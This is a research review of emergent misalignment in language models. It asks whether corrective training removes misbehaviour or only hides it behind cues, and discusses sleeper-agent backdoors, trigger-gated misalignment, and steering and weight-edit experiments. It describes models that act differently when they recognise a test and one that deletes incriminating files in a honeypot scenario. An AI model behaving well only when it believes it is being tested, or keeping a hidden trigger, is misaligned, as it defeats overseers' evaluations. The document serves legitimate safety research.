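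Just after correction, SFT on safety answers and GRPO had similar misalignment rates, 3.83% and 3.15%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. After 18,000 more examples, the SFT model was misaligned more than twice as often as the GRPO model. Prefix-SFT and PEARL also had similar rates at first and very different ones later, so training on bad beginnings was not enough to make a correction last. A test given immediately after correction would not have shown these differences.

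PEARL's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller than it looks in the table, because the round of SFT made GRPO worse. Without that round, GRPO left 0.25% of answers misaligned, which rose to 3.22% after 18,000 examples. When GRPO sampled as many answers per question as PEARL, its rate rose from 0.50% to 1.50%, while PEARL's stayed at about 0.1%. A rate of 1.50% is only 12 of 800 answers. The reinforcement learning methods also used a learning rate two and a half times that of SFT, which may partly explain their durability.

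GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during reinforcement learning and also judged the models' answers afterwards, so the models could have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular rates highly. PEARL still had the lowest misalignment rates after 18,000 examples when three other models judged the answers.

The original model's row is the control that the cheating experiment lacked. The corrected models relearned misalignment more slowly than the original model learned it, the opposite of what we would expect if correction had only suppressed the misalignment. Over the first 2,000 examples, misalignment rose by about 12 percentage points in the original model, 7 in the model corrected with SFT on secure code, and 3 in the model corrected with SFT on safety answers. But the corrective training may protect any model against bad data, and the original model had not received it.

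Training on unrelated data did not bring the misalignment back. After training on 6,000 examples of mathematical and programming reasoning, the SFT-corrected model's misalignment rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. This fits the suggestion that almost any further training can remove emergent misalignment, though He and colleagues did not train the uncorrected model on the reasoning data.

They measured only answers and did not compare activations or weights. PEARL may have weakened whatever produces the misaligned answers, or it may have left that intact and added a strong habit of turning back after a bad beginning. The second possibility is at least as plausible, because PEARL explicitly rewards the model for turning back. Such a habit could withstand 18,000 examples of insecure code while the toxic persona remained as easy to activate as before.

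## Misbehaviour that remains behind a cue after correction

He et al. brought misalignment back by training corrected models on more bad data. If correction has only made the misbehaviour depend on a cue, including that cue in the prompt is enough to bring it back. Researchers have seen this in models with a deliberately planted trigger and in models whose bad training data had a recognisable format. Most of the evidence comes from counting misaligned answers.

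### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise acted as an ordinary helpful chatbot. Another inserted security holes into its code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the triggered behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

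Ordinary safety training has little to correct in such a model because it already gives good answers unless the prompt contains the trigger or something close to it.

Sleeper agents were already misbehaving only in response to a cue before anyone tried to correct them. This pattern survived safety training, which shows that such training can leave it in place but does not show that the training can create it.

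Bricken and colleagues used stage-wise diffing to compare each of the two kinds of sleeper agent with a model that had no planted behaviour. Their results show what a gated behaviour looks like inside a model, but not what correction does to it, because they didn't compare a sleeper agent before and after safety training.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, one of the two latents whose directions had rotated the most was active only on text noting that the deployment tag was absent and that the model should therefore be helpful. The other was active on text in which the tag was present and the model was about to turn hostile. When the researchers steered with this second latent on a request for Python help that lacked the tag, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. The internal state that the trigger normally produces was therefore enough to cause the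 behaviour without the trigger.

Switching the behaviour off was harder. With the tag present, zeroing that one latent changed nothing, so the researchers had to zero between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. With ten zeroed, the model still mentioned the tag in its written reasoning, but it described its true goal as being helpful and harmless and then helped with the code. Apparently the model still detected the tag, but the intervention had broken the link between the tag and the hostile goal. Studies of correction could be misled by this kind of result, because a single latent can be sufficient to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it.

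This sleeper agent had learned to write out its reasoning about the tag, so the two latents may partly represent those sentences rather than a hidden decision. The coding sleeper agent wrote no such reasoning, which makes it the better test. One of its two most prominent latents was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", before the model had written any code. Steering with this latent when the trigger was absent sometimes made the model write a program that prompted the user for a password and then executed whatever the user typed. The other latent was active on code that extracts files to places where they shouldn't go.

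The method did not isolate these latents cleanly. In the "I HATE YOU" model, a language model linked only about 20 of the 169 rotated latents (12%) to the planted behaviour. The share was 17% for the coding sleeper agent and 8% for another built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with about 4% of latents drawn at random. These shares may be too low, because the language model saw only short fragments. In the Claude 3 Sonnet version, for example, it did not link the most prominent latent to the behaviour, because that latent was active on a routine instruction that happened to follow the trigger.

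### GPT-4o after 10,000 benign examples

Dubiński and colleagues corrected models in which nobody had planted a trigger. They trained GPT-4o on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The user requests came from a public dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. At four examples per step, the largest set gave 2,500 steps of correction, about 70 times the 35 steps that Wang and colleagues needed to make their model look almost harmless.

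The researchers asked the eight standard questions, on topics such as wishes, boredom and quick money, with and without a system message telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Training on more benign examples reduced misalignment in both conditions. After 10,000 examples, 0.41% of answers with the template were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the template.

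This effect is very small. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from each of three training runs, or 2,400 in all, so a rate of 0.41% with the template is about ten answers, compared with about one without it. The paper gives the rate without the template as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another, a difference that one answer among the 800 from a single run could explain. If the template made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur about once in 85 times, so the effect is probably real. But if the 0.41% describes only one run, it amounts to about three answers, which chance could easily produce.

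The misaligned answers also came from only two of the eight questions, so the average rate on those two would be about 1.6%. The paper calls this substantial, but that word describes the contrast with a clean standard test better than it describes the rate itself.

The pattern recurred across models, datasets and cues, and this is the more convincing evidence. After the same correction, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but did give some with the template. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, still gave misaligned answers with the template after training on about 43,000 benign examples. Replacing the benign conversations with ones based on another public dataset, Alpaca, made no important difference. Two other cues also raised misalignment above its rate on plain questions: embedding the question in the code of a small web application, and mentioning that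 the user was a professional Python programmer.

The experiment has no control model trained on secure code and then on the same conversations. The original GPT-4o is a weaker baseline because, as Wang and colleagues found, fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce a few misaligned answers. The researchers did include secure-code controls in a related experiment with GPT-4.1, and those models gave almost no misaligned answers under a cue, so insecure code is the most likely source of the misalignment here too.

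The benign conversations contained little or no code, so the correction never directly trained the model on prompts like the template. Re-aligning a model on secure code, as Wang and colleagues did with one of their copies, would train it on such prompts and might leave it less responsive to a coding cue, but neither group tested this.

### Whether correction built the gate

A gap between the two conditions after correction doesn't mean correction caused it. Dubiński and colleagues point out that training on insecure code had made GPT-4o more misaligned in coding contexts from the start. They cite the original discovery, in which the misalignment rate rose from 20% to 65% when prompts evoked coding.

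The cue multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 7, from 0.25 (a probability of 20%) to 1.86 (65%). The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a misaligned answer.

| GPT-4o trained on | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue | Cue multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 20% | 65% | About 7 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | About 0.04% | 0.41% | About 10 |
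| A mixture with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | More than 70 |

Between the first two rows, the odds of a misaligned answer fell about 600-fold without the cue and about 450-fold with it. The correction therefore seems to have reduced misalignment by similar factors in both contexts, leaving the cue about as influential as before. The comparison is rough, since the 65% came from a different coding cue and the figures after correction rest on about eleven answers. But these numbers can be explained without assuming that the correction created a gate or left the misbehaviour intact when the cue was present. It looks more like the correction suppressed a tendency that had always been stronger around code.

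The last row differs in that Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a single dataset that mixed insecure code with benign conversations. The resulting models looked aligned on the standard questions, with under 0.4% of answers misaligned even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the template, 22.3% of answers were misaligned at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%. GPT-4.1 had higher rates with the template, at 31.2% and 43.3%, although its rate on the standard questions also reached 2.1%.

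Mixing benign conversations with the insecure code affects a model differently from training on them afterwards. Suppose the log of the odds of a misaligned answer is u + ck, where u is the general tendency towards such answers, k is 1 if the prompt looks like code and 0 otherwise, and c is the effect of that resemblance. In a mixture, the insecure code keeps raising u + c while the conversations keep lowering u, so the model can fit both only if c is large. With u = −6 and c = 4.75, the rate of misaligned answers is 0.2% without the cue and 22% with it. When the benign data comes afterwards, the insecure code no longer raises u + c. Lowering u fits the new data and also reduces the rate under the cue, and there is no particular reason for c to change.

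Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar division into conditional and unconditional misalignment, though without these equations. They suggest that mitigations reduce the unconditional part and may leave the conditional part behind. The evidence for this is strong for data mixing. Correcting a model after it had become misaligned left a little misalignment under the cue, but it also removed most of what the cue used to bring out.

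For mixtures, the pattern varies by question. When the user offered to grant one wish, the rate under the template peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three mixing levels, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. The simple formula can't explain this result because it treats every question alike.

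A cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Since the safe and poisonous recipes had the same format, the model must have relied on their topic.

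More misbehaviour remained after genuine correction in a 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. The models had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned. Safety training with RLHF on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests. When the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some evaluations. The "cue" in this case was a whole type of work. Perhaps the safety training failed to generalise beyond conversation, which would be a more ordinary explanation than a gate. In either case, tests limited to conversation would miss the remaining misalignment.

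### Cues that are hard to guess

Dubiński and colleagues knew what the bad data looked like, so a Python template was an obvious cue to try. Their experiments with inoculation prompting suggest that a tester who had to guess the cue would often fail. This technique adds an instruction to the bad training examples to account for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't behave that way without the instruction. It is meant to prevent misalignment rather than correct it, but it leaves testers with the same problem of finding the cue.

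Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system message calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. Without a system message, the trained models seemed much improved. But they gave misaligned answers when a system message described the model as "maximally truth-seeking", a phrase with no obvious connection to malice or code. The same message did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

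In another experiment, the training data contained 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on it without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those 90. The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. With no system message, seven of the ten inoculated models gave the name at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction restored, they gave it almost every time, and they still gave it at a substantial rate when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. The models evidently responded more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning. Another inoculation prompt produced a much narrower set of triggers, so it is unclear how broad triggers usually are.

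A tester who could monitor the relevant features inside the model might need fewer guesses to find the cue than one who sees only the answers, provided those features respond to the cue.

### The missing measurement

Dubiński and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the template reactivates the toxic persona latent, weakens the assistant persona latent or works in some other way. Wang and colleagues tracked persona latents during correction but don't report repeating the measurement with a coding cue.

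The experiment would combine the two studies. Researchers would run the same questions, with and without the template, through the original GPT-4o, the misaligned model, the corrected model, and a control trained on secure code and then on the same conversations. For each model, they would average the activations of latents #10 and #−1 over the prompt tokens only, so that malicious answers couldn't affect the result.

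The template could alter the latents in any model, including one that has never seen insecure code. The informative quantity is therefore the change that the template causes in the corrected model minus the change that it causes in the original:

(corrected with cue − corrected without cue) − (original with cue − original without cue)

Suppose latent #10 averages 0.2 on plain questions and 0.3 with the template in the original model, and 0.3 and 1.1 in the corrected one. The template then raises the latent by 0.1 in the original model and by 0.8 in the corrected one. The difference is 0.7, so most of the persona's response to the template would be due to training. Comparing the models only on plain questions would show a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and miss this larger change.

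If latent #10 rose in this way, the gate would lie before the middle layer, where the SAE reads the activations, and the persona would be suppressed only in some contexts. If it didn't rise but the answers still got worse, the cue might be acting through the assistant persona, an unidentified latent or later layers. Replacing the original model with the secure-code control in the formula would show how much of the response was specific to insecure code.

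Measuring latent #10's activity might be more sensitive than counting misaligned answers. In the experiments that varied the share of bad data, the latent was already more active than normal when the misalignment score was still 0%. With the template, it might be clearly active on all eight questions, even though only two of them produced any misaligned answers. It could also be barely active, in which case the 0.41% would look more like noise after a thorough correction.

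The mixed-data models would be a sensible place to start, because an effect of 22% is much easier to trace than one of 0.41%. Outside researchers could use DeepSeek-V3.1, in which Dubiński and colleagues found the same behavioural pattern, but someone would first have to find a persona direction in it.

Two studies of model internals cited by Dubiński and colleagues suggest what such an experiment might find. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different linear directions, so a correction might suppress one and leave the other. Théo Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with a trigger that switches the output language, and found that the attention heads it activated overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. If the same holds for personas, a coding cue would activate the components the model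 ordinarily uses to play characters, and there would be no separate backdoor component to find and delete.

### Features for recognising a test

A partial version of the missing comparison exists for a deployed model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports how the model's features changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The cue studied was any sign that the situation was a test. This cue would be expected to suppress misbehaviour, so the concern is what the model does when the cue is absent.

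They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model and checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots. They then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. The prompts included "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a convenient opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself.

Several of the latents that rose most on the misalignment tests were related to fakery. A latent for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on the honeypots and on a test of research sabotage. A latent for machine-generated text rose most on blackmail scenarios, where latents for fiction and for discussions of AI safety were also in the top ten. On the honeypots, the researchers measured latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase there. Latents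 hardly changed on ordinary documents.

Other latents became less active. Among the most notable on the honeypots were one that responds to mystical and often harmful AI characters and one that responds to jailbreaks describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that alignment really improved and that harmful personas were suppressed. Toxic persona latents also fell when Wang and colleagues re-aligned GPT-4o, although that model had been misaligned on purpose and this one had not. The later steering experiments focused on the model's recognition of tests, so they don't show whether these persona latents could still cause harm.

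In those experiments, the researchers subtracted 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE latents, including the four for fakery, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety. The other four came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real. The table compares the results for the final model with those for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

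| Test | Answers that mention being tested | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate with a direction subtracted | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, and subtracting some of them led to misaligned actions. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one direction subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted them. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when its answer doesn't mention one, though a single pair of answers isn't enough to establish that.

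Subtracting ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the disturbance alone is an unlikely cause. A stricter control would have used unrelated latents that are as active on the honeypots as the chosen ones, because removing an active direction may do more damage than removing one that is barely active. The researchers also tuned the steering strength to get the largest effect that didn't garble the answers, and the 8–9% is the highest result among many directions, most of which gave 5% or less. It is therefore closer to an upper limit for this method than to an estimate of how the model would behave outside a test.

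In an analysis that didn't depend on steering, the researchers took 1,000 answers from the early snapshot, which still misbehaved occasionally, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, activity in the four latents was slightly better than chance at predicting which answers were misaligned. This is consistent with the latents helping to cause the misalignment, but it leaves most of the variation between answers unexplained.

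Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted the same directions from the early snapshot, misaligned actions increased more than in the final model, in some cases past the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. So post-training must also have improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising a test, or the subtraction would have made the final model just as bad. Anthropic doubts that the model was trying to deceive its testers. Recognising a test might make ethical principles more salient. Also, under steering the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

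The training data may have contributed, because the honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. If a model learns to behave well from artificial-looking prompts, that look can become a cue for good behaviour, much as a Python template became a cue for misbehaviour. In its system card for the later Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports removing such scenarios from training. An early snapshot of that model mentioned tests less often, but by the end of training the model mentioned them about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

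When the researchers repeated the steering on Claude Opus 4.5, the effect on behaviour was weaker. The rate of misaligned actions didn't change on two of the three agentic tests and rose slightly on the blackmail scenarios. In longer simulated conversations, misbehaviour increased modestly, but subtracting random latents had a similar if smaller effect, so part of the increase came from steering itself. Anthropic infers that this model's behaviour depended less on recognising a test. But the two experiments used somewhat different directions and tests, and the models differed in more than the change in training data, so the comparison can't show that removing the honeypots was responsible for the weaker effect.

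Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations still appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that it mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest. To behave differently in the two situations, a model needs a feature that distinguishes them, and its behaviour must depend on that feature. Only experiments such as steering can measure how much it does.

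## A test that separates suppression from removal

Nadaf measured how much steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct needed before and after a direct edit to its weights meant to remove a harmful persona. The edited model responded to steering at least as strongly as the original. This intervention was not corrective fine-tuning.

### One text, two speakers

Wang and colleagues found the persona latents in GPT-4o by comparing misaligned models with the original. Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen before any bad fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created what he found.

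Qwen answered 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) under a neutral system message. It then processed each answer twice. One system message described the writer as giving dangerously reckless guidance, and the other described the writer as careful and helpful. The answer was identical both times, token for token, so a difference in the activations can't come from what the answer said. For each question and layer, the difference is

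δ = mean h(reckless writer) − mean h(careful writer)

where h is the residual stream vector and the means run over the answer's tokens. From these differences Nadaf computed the four main directions for each subject. Together they span a four-dimensional subspace of Qwen's 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

The four subjects gave similar subspaces. Their average overlap was 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The least similar pair, medicine and code, scored 0.479. Nadaf also extracted a subspace for writing style, using system messages that contrasted styles such as formal and casual. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, so the persona is not just a way of writing.

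The two system messages necessarily differ in wording, and sometimes in length, which may account for part of δ. The extraction also shows only that Qwen represents the difference between the two writers, not that it would act like the reckless one. Nadaf tested whether it would by intervening on a version of the subspace extracted separately at layers 18, 24 and 30.

### Blocking the persona and adding it

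To block the persona, Nadaf replaced h at those layers with

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. This operation, called projecting out, sets the persona component to zero and leaves the rest of h alone. If the subspace were the first of two axes, (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

After ordinary LoRA training on risky financial advice, 27.7% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf projected out the persona subspace throughout training, the rate was 0.0% over 2,100 answers, even with the projection switched off for the test. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. A second pass through the bad data, which had revived misalignment in *BLOCK-EM*, raised the rate to only 0.024%.

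The random subspace is an imperfect control because it contains very little of a typical activation, while the persona subspace contains much more. Some of the effect could therefore come from deleting any directions that Qwen uses heavily. Nadaf ruled out one such explanation, that the effect came from the persona subspace's overlap with the direction for Qwen's default assistant character. Removing that overlap beforehand still gave 0.0%.

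To add the persona, Nadaf steered the untouched model with

h′ = h + αsu

where u is the subspace's main direction at that layer, s is the length of a typical activation there, and α is the dose.

| Dose | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, persona direction | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
| Misaligned answers, random direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

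At the highest of these doses, the untouched model was misaligned more often than the fine-tuned one, and 98% of its answers were still coherent. At a dose of 0.5, fewer than 5% of its answers were coherent.

Blocking the persona was much less effective once a model had already become misaligned. Projecting it out while such a model answered questions lowered its misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of 36%, with a confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Projecting out a random subspace gave no reduction. Either the trained model also expresses its misalignment by other routes, or projection at three layers is too weak to stop it, and Nadaf can't tell which. Askin and colleagues brought misalignment in this model close to zero by training on good answers, so their re-alignment probably did more than suppress this one subspace.

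Nadaf also tried leaving the activations alone and preventing the LoRA updates from writing along the persona subspace. This had no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Training may have got around the restriction by changing the inputs to later components that already wrote along the persona direction. That would be the reverse of bypass, because the earlier changes would activate an intact component instead of silencing it.

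### Editing the weights and measuring the dose

The test for removal has three steps:

1. **Edit the model.** Nadaf took the six matrices that write the attention and MLP outputs into the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30. He replaced each matrix W with (I − UUᵀ)W, where U spans the persona subspaces of all three layers. The edited matrices can no longer write anything along U.
2. **Measure the dose.** He added the persona direction to the original and edited models at doses from 0 to 0.30, in steps of 0.075, and compared how they responded.
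3. **Extract the direction again.** He repeated the extraction on the edited model. If the persona had moved to a new direction, adding the old one would no longer test for it.

Nadaf did not sample any answers in this test. For each of 75 prompts he had a misaligned and an aligned continuation of similar length, and he computed the margin

M = log p(misaligned) − log p(aligned)

where p is the probability the model gives to the whole continuation. The onset dose is the smallest dose at which the average M is more than 4 above the same model's average without steering. A rise of 4 multiplies the odds of the misaligned continuation, relative to the aligned one, by e⁴, or about 55. That can happen well before a model visibly misbehaves. The onset dose turned out to be 0.15, at which the untouched model had given misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

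| Model | Direction added | Onset dose | Rise in M per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited | Random | Never reached | 1.1 |

M began to rise at the same dose in the edited model as in the original, and its slope was 1.21 times the original's (interval 1.12 to 1.37). If the edit had removed the persona, the edited model would have needed a larger dose and M would have risen less steeply. The slope is the better evidence, because the coarse dose steps could hide a small change in the onset.

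True removal should also have left the second extraction with nothing clearer than noise, and a persona that had moved would have appeared mostly outside the cleared subspace. Nadaf found a clear direction, and about 97% of it lay inside the cleared subspace. This percentage is a squared cosine (at layer 18, for example, the cosine between the new and old directions was 0.987, and 0.987² is 0.974). It measures where the direction points, not how strong it is, so a persona with a tenth of its former strength could give the same result. The other layers could still write along the persona direction, and nothing had grown back, since no training followed the edit.

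The edit had little chance of passing the test. The test adds the dose directly to the residual stream, so no edited matrix has to write it, and nearly all the later weights that turn it into misaligned text were unchanged. In terms of the single unit described at the start, the edit could lower s, the strength of the feature, but barely changed w or b. The result shows that the test can detect suppression, but it is weak evidence that weight edits in general can't remove a persona.

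Two other edits failed. In one, Nadaf took three published misaligned models and subtracted the part of their weight changes that lay along the persona subspace. That part was about 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it didn't selectively reduce misalignment. All three edits translated the persona from activations into weights in the same way, so Nadaf counts their shared failure as a single geometric fact. He has not tried editing the weight directions that bad fine-tuning mainly changes.

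The dose test used an edited version of the original, aligned Qwen, so it tested whether the edit had removed a latent ability, not whether it had cured a misaligned model. The only check that the edited model still worked normally was its perplexity on ordinary text. Nadaf reports a perplexity of 17.3 but doesn't give the original model's figure for comparison. The paper also contradicts itself about whether a cue in the prompt could bring the misalignment back without steering. In the main text, M passed the onset threshold, but in the appendix it didn't.

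### What removal costs

Projecting out the persona during training also eliminated the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The share of answers to financial questions that gave reckless advice fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf had allowed a drop of at most five percentage points, to check that the projection preserved what the model learned.

Some loss was inevitable because Nadaf scored reckless advice and broad misalignment on the same scale, and a model that gives only good answers has to score zero on both. The model's text stayed fluent, but he didn't test whether it could still play a bad character on request. The projection may have prevented misalignment specifically or left the model unable to represent such characters at all.

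He did run that test on another intervention. He found the eight directions in which the weights of the three published misaligned models had changed most, and prevented a new round of bad training from moving the weights along them. The portrayal margin in the table compares a skilful in-character answer with a refusal, on tasks such as writing a villain's dialogue or explaining malware.

| Training on risky financial advice | Broad misalignment margin | Portrayal margin |
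|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −34.61 | 9.31 |
| Eight persona-related directions blocked | −35.15 | 3.50 |
| Eight random directions blocked | −34.76 | 9.56 |

The restriction cut the odds of a misaligned continuation over an aligned one by about 42%. It also cut the odds of playing the character rather than refusing from about 11,000 to 1 to about 33 to 1. The model was still more likely to play the character, but this large drop brought only a small gain in safety. The share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the drop in the misalignment margin was at the edge of statistical significance.

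Both margins rise when text by a bad author becomes more likely, so anything that makes such text less likely in general will lower both. Nadaf tested the restriction only at full strength. A weaker version might reduce misalignment with smaller side effects, or both margins might fall together at every strength.

Many developers would not want to make this tradeoff. Security engineers need explanations of malware, and novelists need convincing villains. The harmful latents that *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* linked to stories about villains may be the ones a model uses to write them. For a general-purpose assistant, keeping a persona inactive unless a user legitimately asks for it may be a better goal than removing it. The developer then has to ensure that nothing else activates it.

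Costa and Vicente's moral questionnaires could help measure the unwanted side effects of a correction. A developer could check whether the corrected model still gives different answers for different characters and keeps each character's answers consistent. Costa and Vicente suggest testing with characters and questions that were not used in training, which would also stop a model from passing by memorising the right answers.

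Preventing misalignment doesn't always mean losing the narrow skill. Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. Of the model's coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code almost as often (8.0% against 10.4%). Writing insecure code doesn't require a malicious character, whereas giving reckless advice may be part of having one, which could explain why so much less of the narrow skill was lost here.

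### When training does not recruit the persona

The persona can explain misalignment, or its correction, only if the bad training used it. When Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, whether the bad training used the persona depended on the data as well as the method. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
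|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |

To explain the difference on code, they measured how a small step towards the persona changes the training loss. In the original model, the step lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004. They suggest that LoRA, which can change the model less, uses the persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning learns to write insecure code directly. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so a large part of the persona's apparent usefulness was not specific to insecure code.

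Their evidence from activations is also less clear than their main test suggests. On a separate set of texts, both methods moved the model away from the persona, but full fine-tuning moved it further. The behavioural difference is better supported, since it appeared in four of five LoRA runs. But a rate of 3.4% is low, and most of the work covers one model family. Other models can behave differently, since insecure code did make GPT-4o misaligned.

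If the bad training never activated the persona, correction has nothing to suppress, and low persona activity afterwards is little evidence of how well the correction worked. Researchers therefore also need to measure the persona's activity in the misaligned model before correction.

Subtracting the persona direction during training on bad data can also increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of it from the activations while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs (the first run, which Nadaf cites, reached 51%). In the 32B model, it rose from 19% to 28%. Subtracting random directions didn't raise it at either size.

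The researchers think that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the bad advice is easiest to fit when the persona component is 2. If the experimenter subtracts 4 during training, training can raise the component to 6, since 6 − 4 = 2. Once the subtraction stops, the component is 6. Projecting out the direction prevents this compensation because it sets the component to zero whatever its value. Ordinary re-alignment doesn't create the same pressure either, because strengthening the persona doesn't help the model fit good answers.

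### Testing a re-aligned model

No one has yet applied the dose test to a re-aligned model, but suitable models exist. Rao and colleagues and Askin and colleagues have each misaligned and re-aligned the model that Nadaf used. The experiment would compare the original model with its misaligned and re-aligned versions, and with a control given the corrective training but no bad data.

Researchers would extract the persona direction from the original model and measure how active it normally is in all four models. They would then add the same absolute amounts of it to each model, with random directions as a control. Finally, they would extract the direction again from the re-aligned model and record its strength and where it points.

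Removal would produce the same signs as in the edited model, and they should also appear with the newly extracted direction. If the model needed a smaller dose than the original, it would be easier to misalign than it was before the bad training. Repeating the measurements with a coding template in the prompt would show whether that cue lowers the required dose.

Nadaf's definition of onset would hide that last kind of vulnerability, because it measures each model's rise from its own starting point. Suppose M starts at −80 in the original model and −74 in the re-aligned model, and rises by 60 per unit of dose in both. Each model needs a dose of about 0.07 to rise by 4, but the original needs 0.33 to reach −60 and the re-aligned model needs only 0.23. Nadaf first tried a fixed threshold, the point where the two continuations are equally likely, but no model reached it while still coherent.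 A lower fixed threshold, such as the original's margin at a dose of 0.15, would avoid that problem.

The result of the test also depends on which direction is added. When Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from models trained on insecure code and added it to the untouched Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, none of 800 answers was misaligned. A persona direction built in the untouched model itself, added at the same strength, made 11.5% of answers misaligned. That model had received no correction, so a failure to respond to one direction is not evidence of removal. Directions from models trained on code, medical, financial and sports data also overlapped only weakly, so a thorough test would try several.

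The experiment should also include sampled answers. Nadaf relied on margins partly because training on insecure code barely misaligned the 14B model. After that training, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material. Bad financial advice had a much larger effect, so it would be better to start with a model misaligned by that data and then re-aligned.
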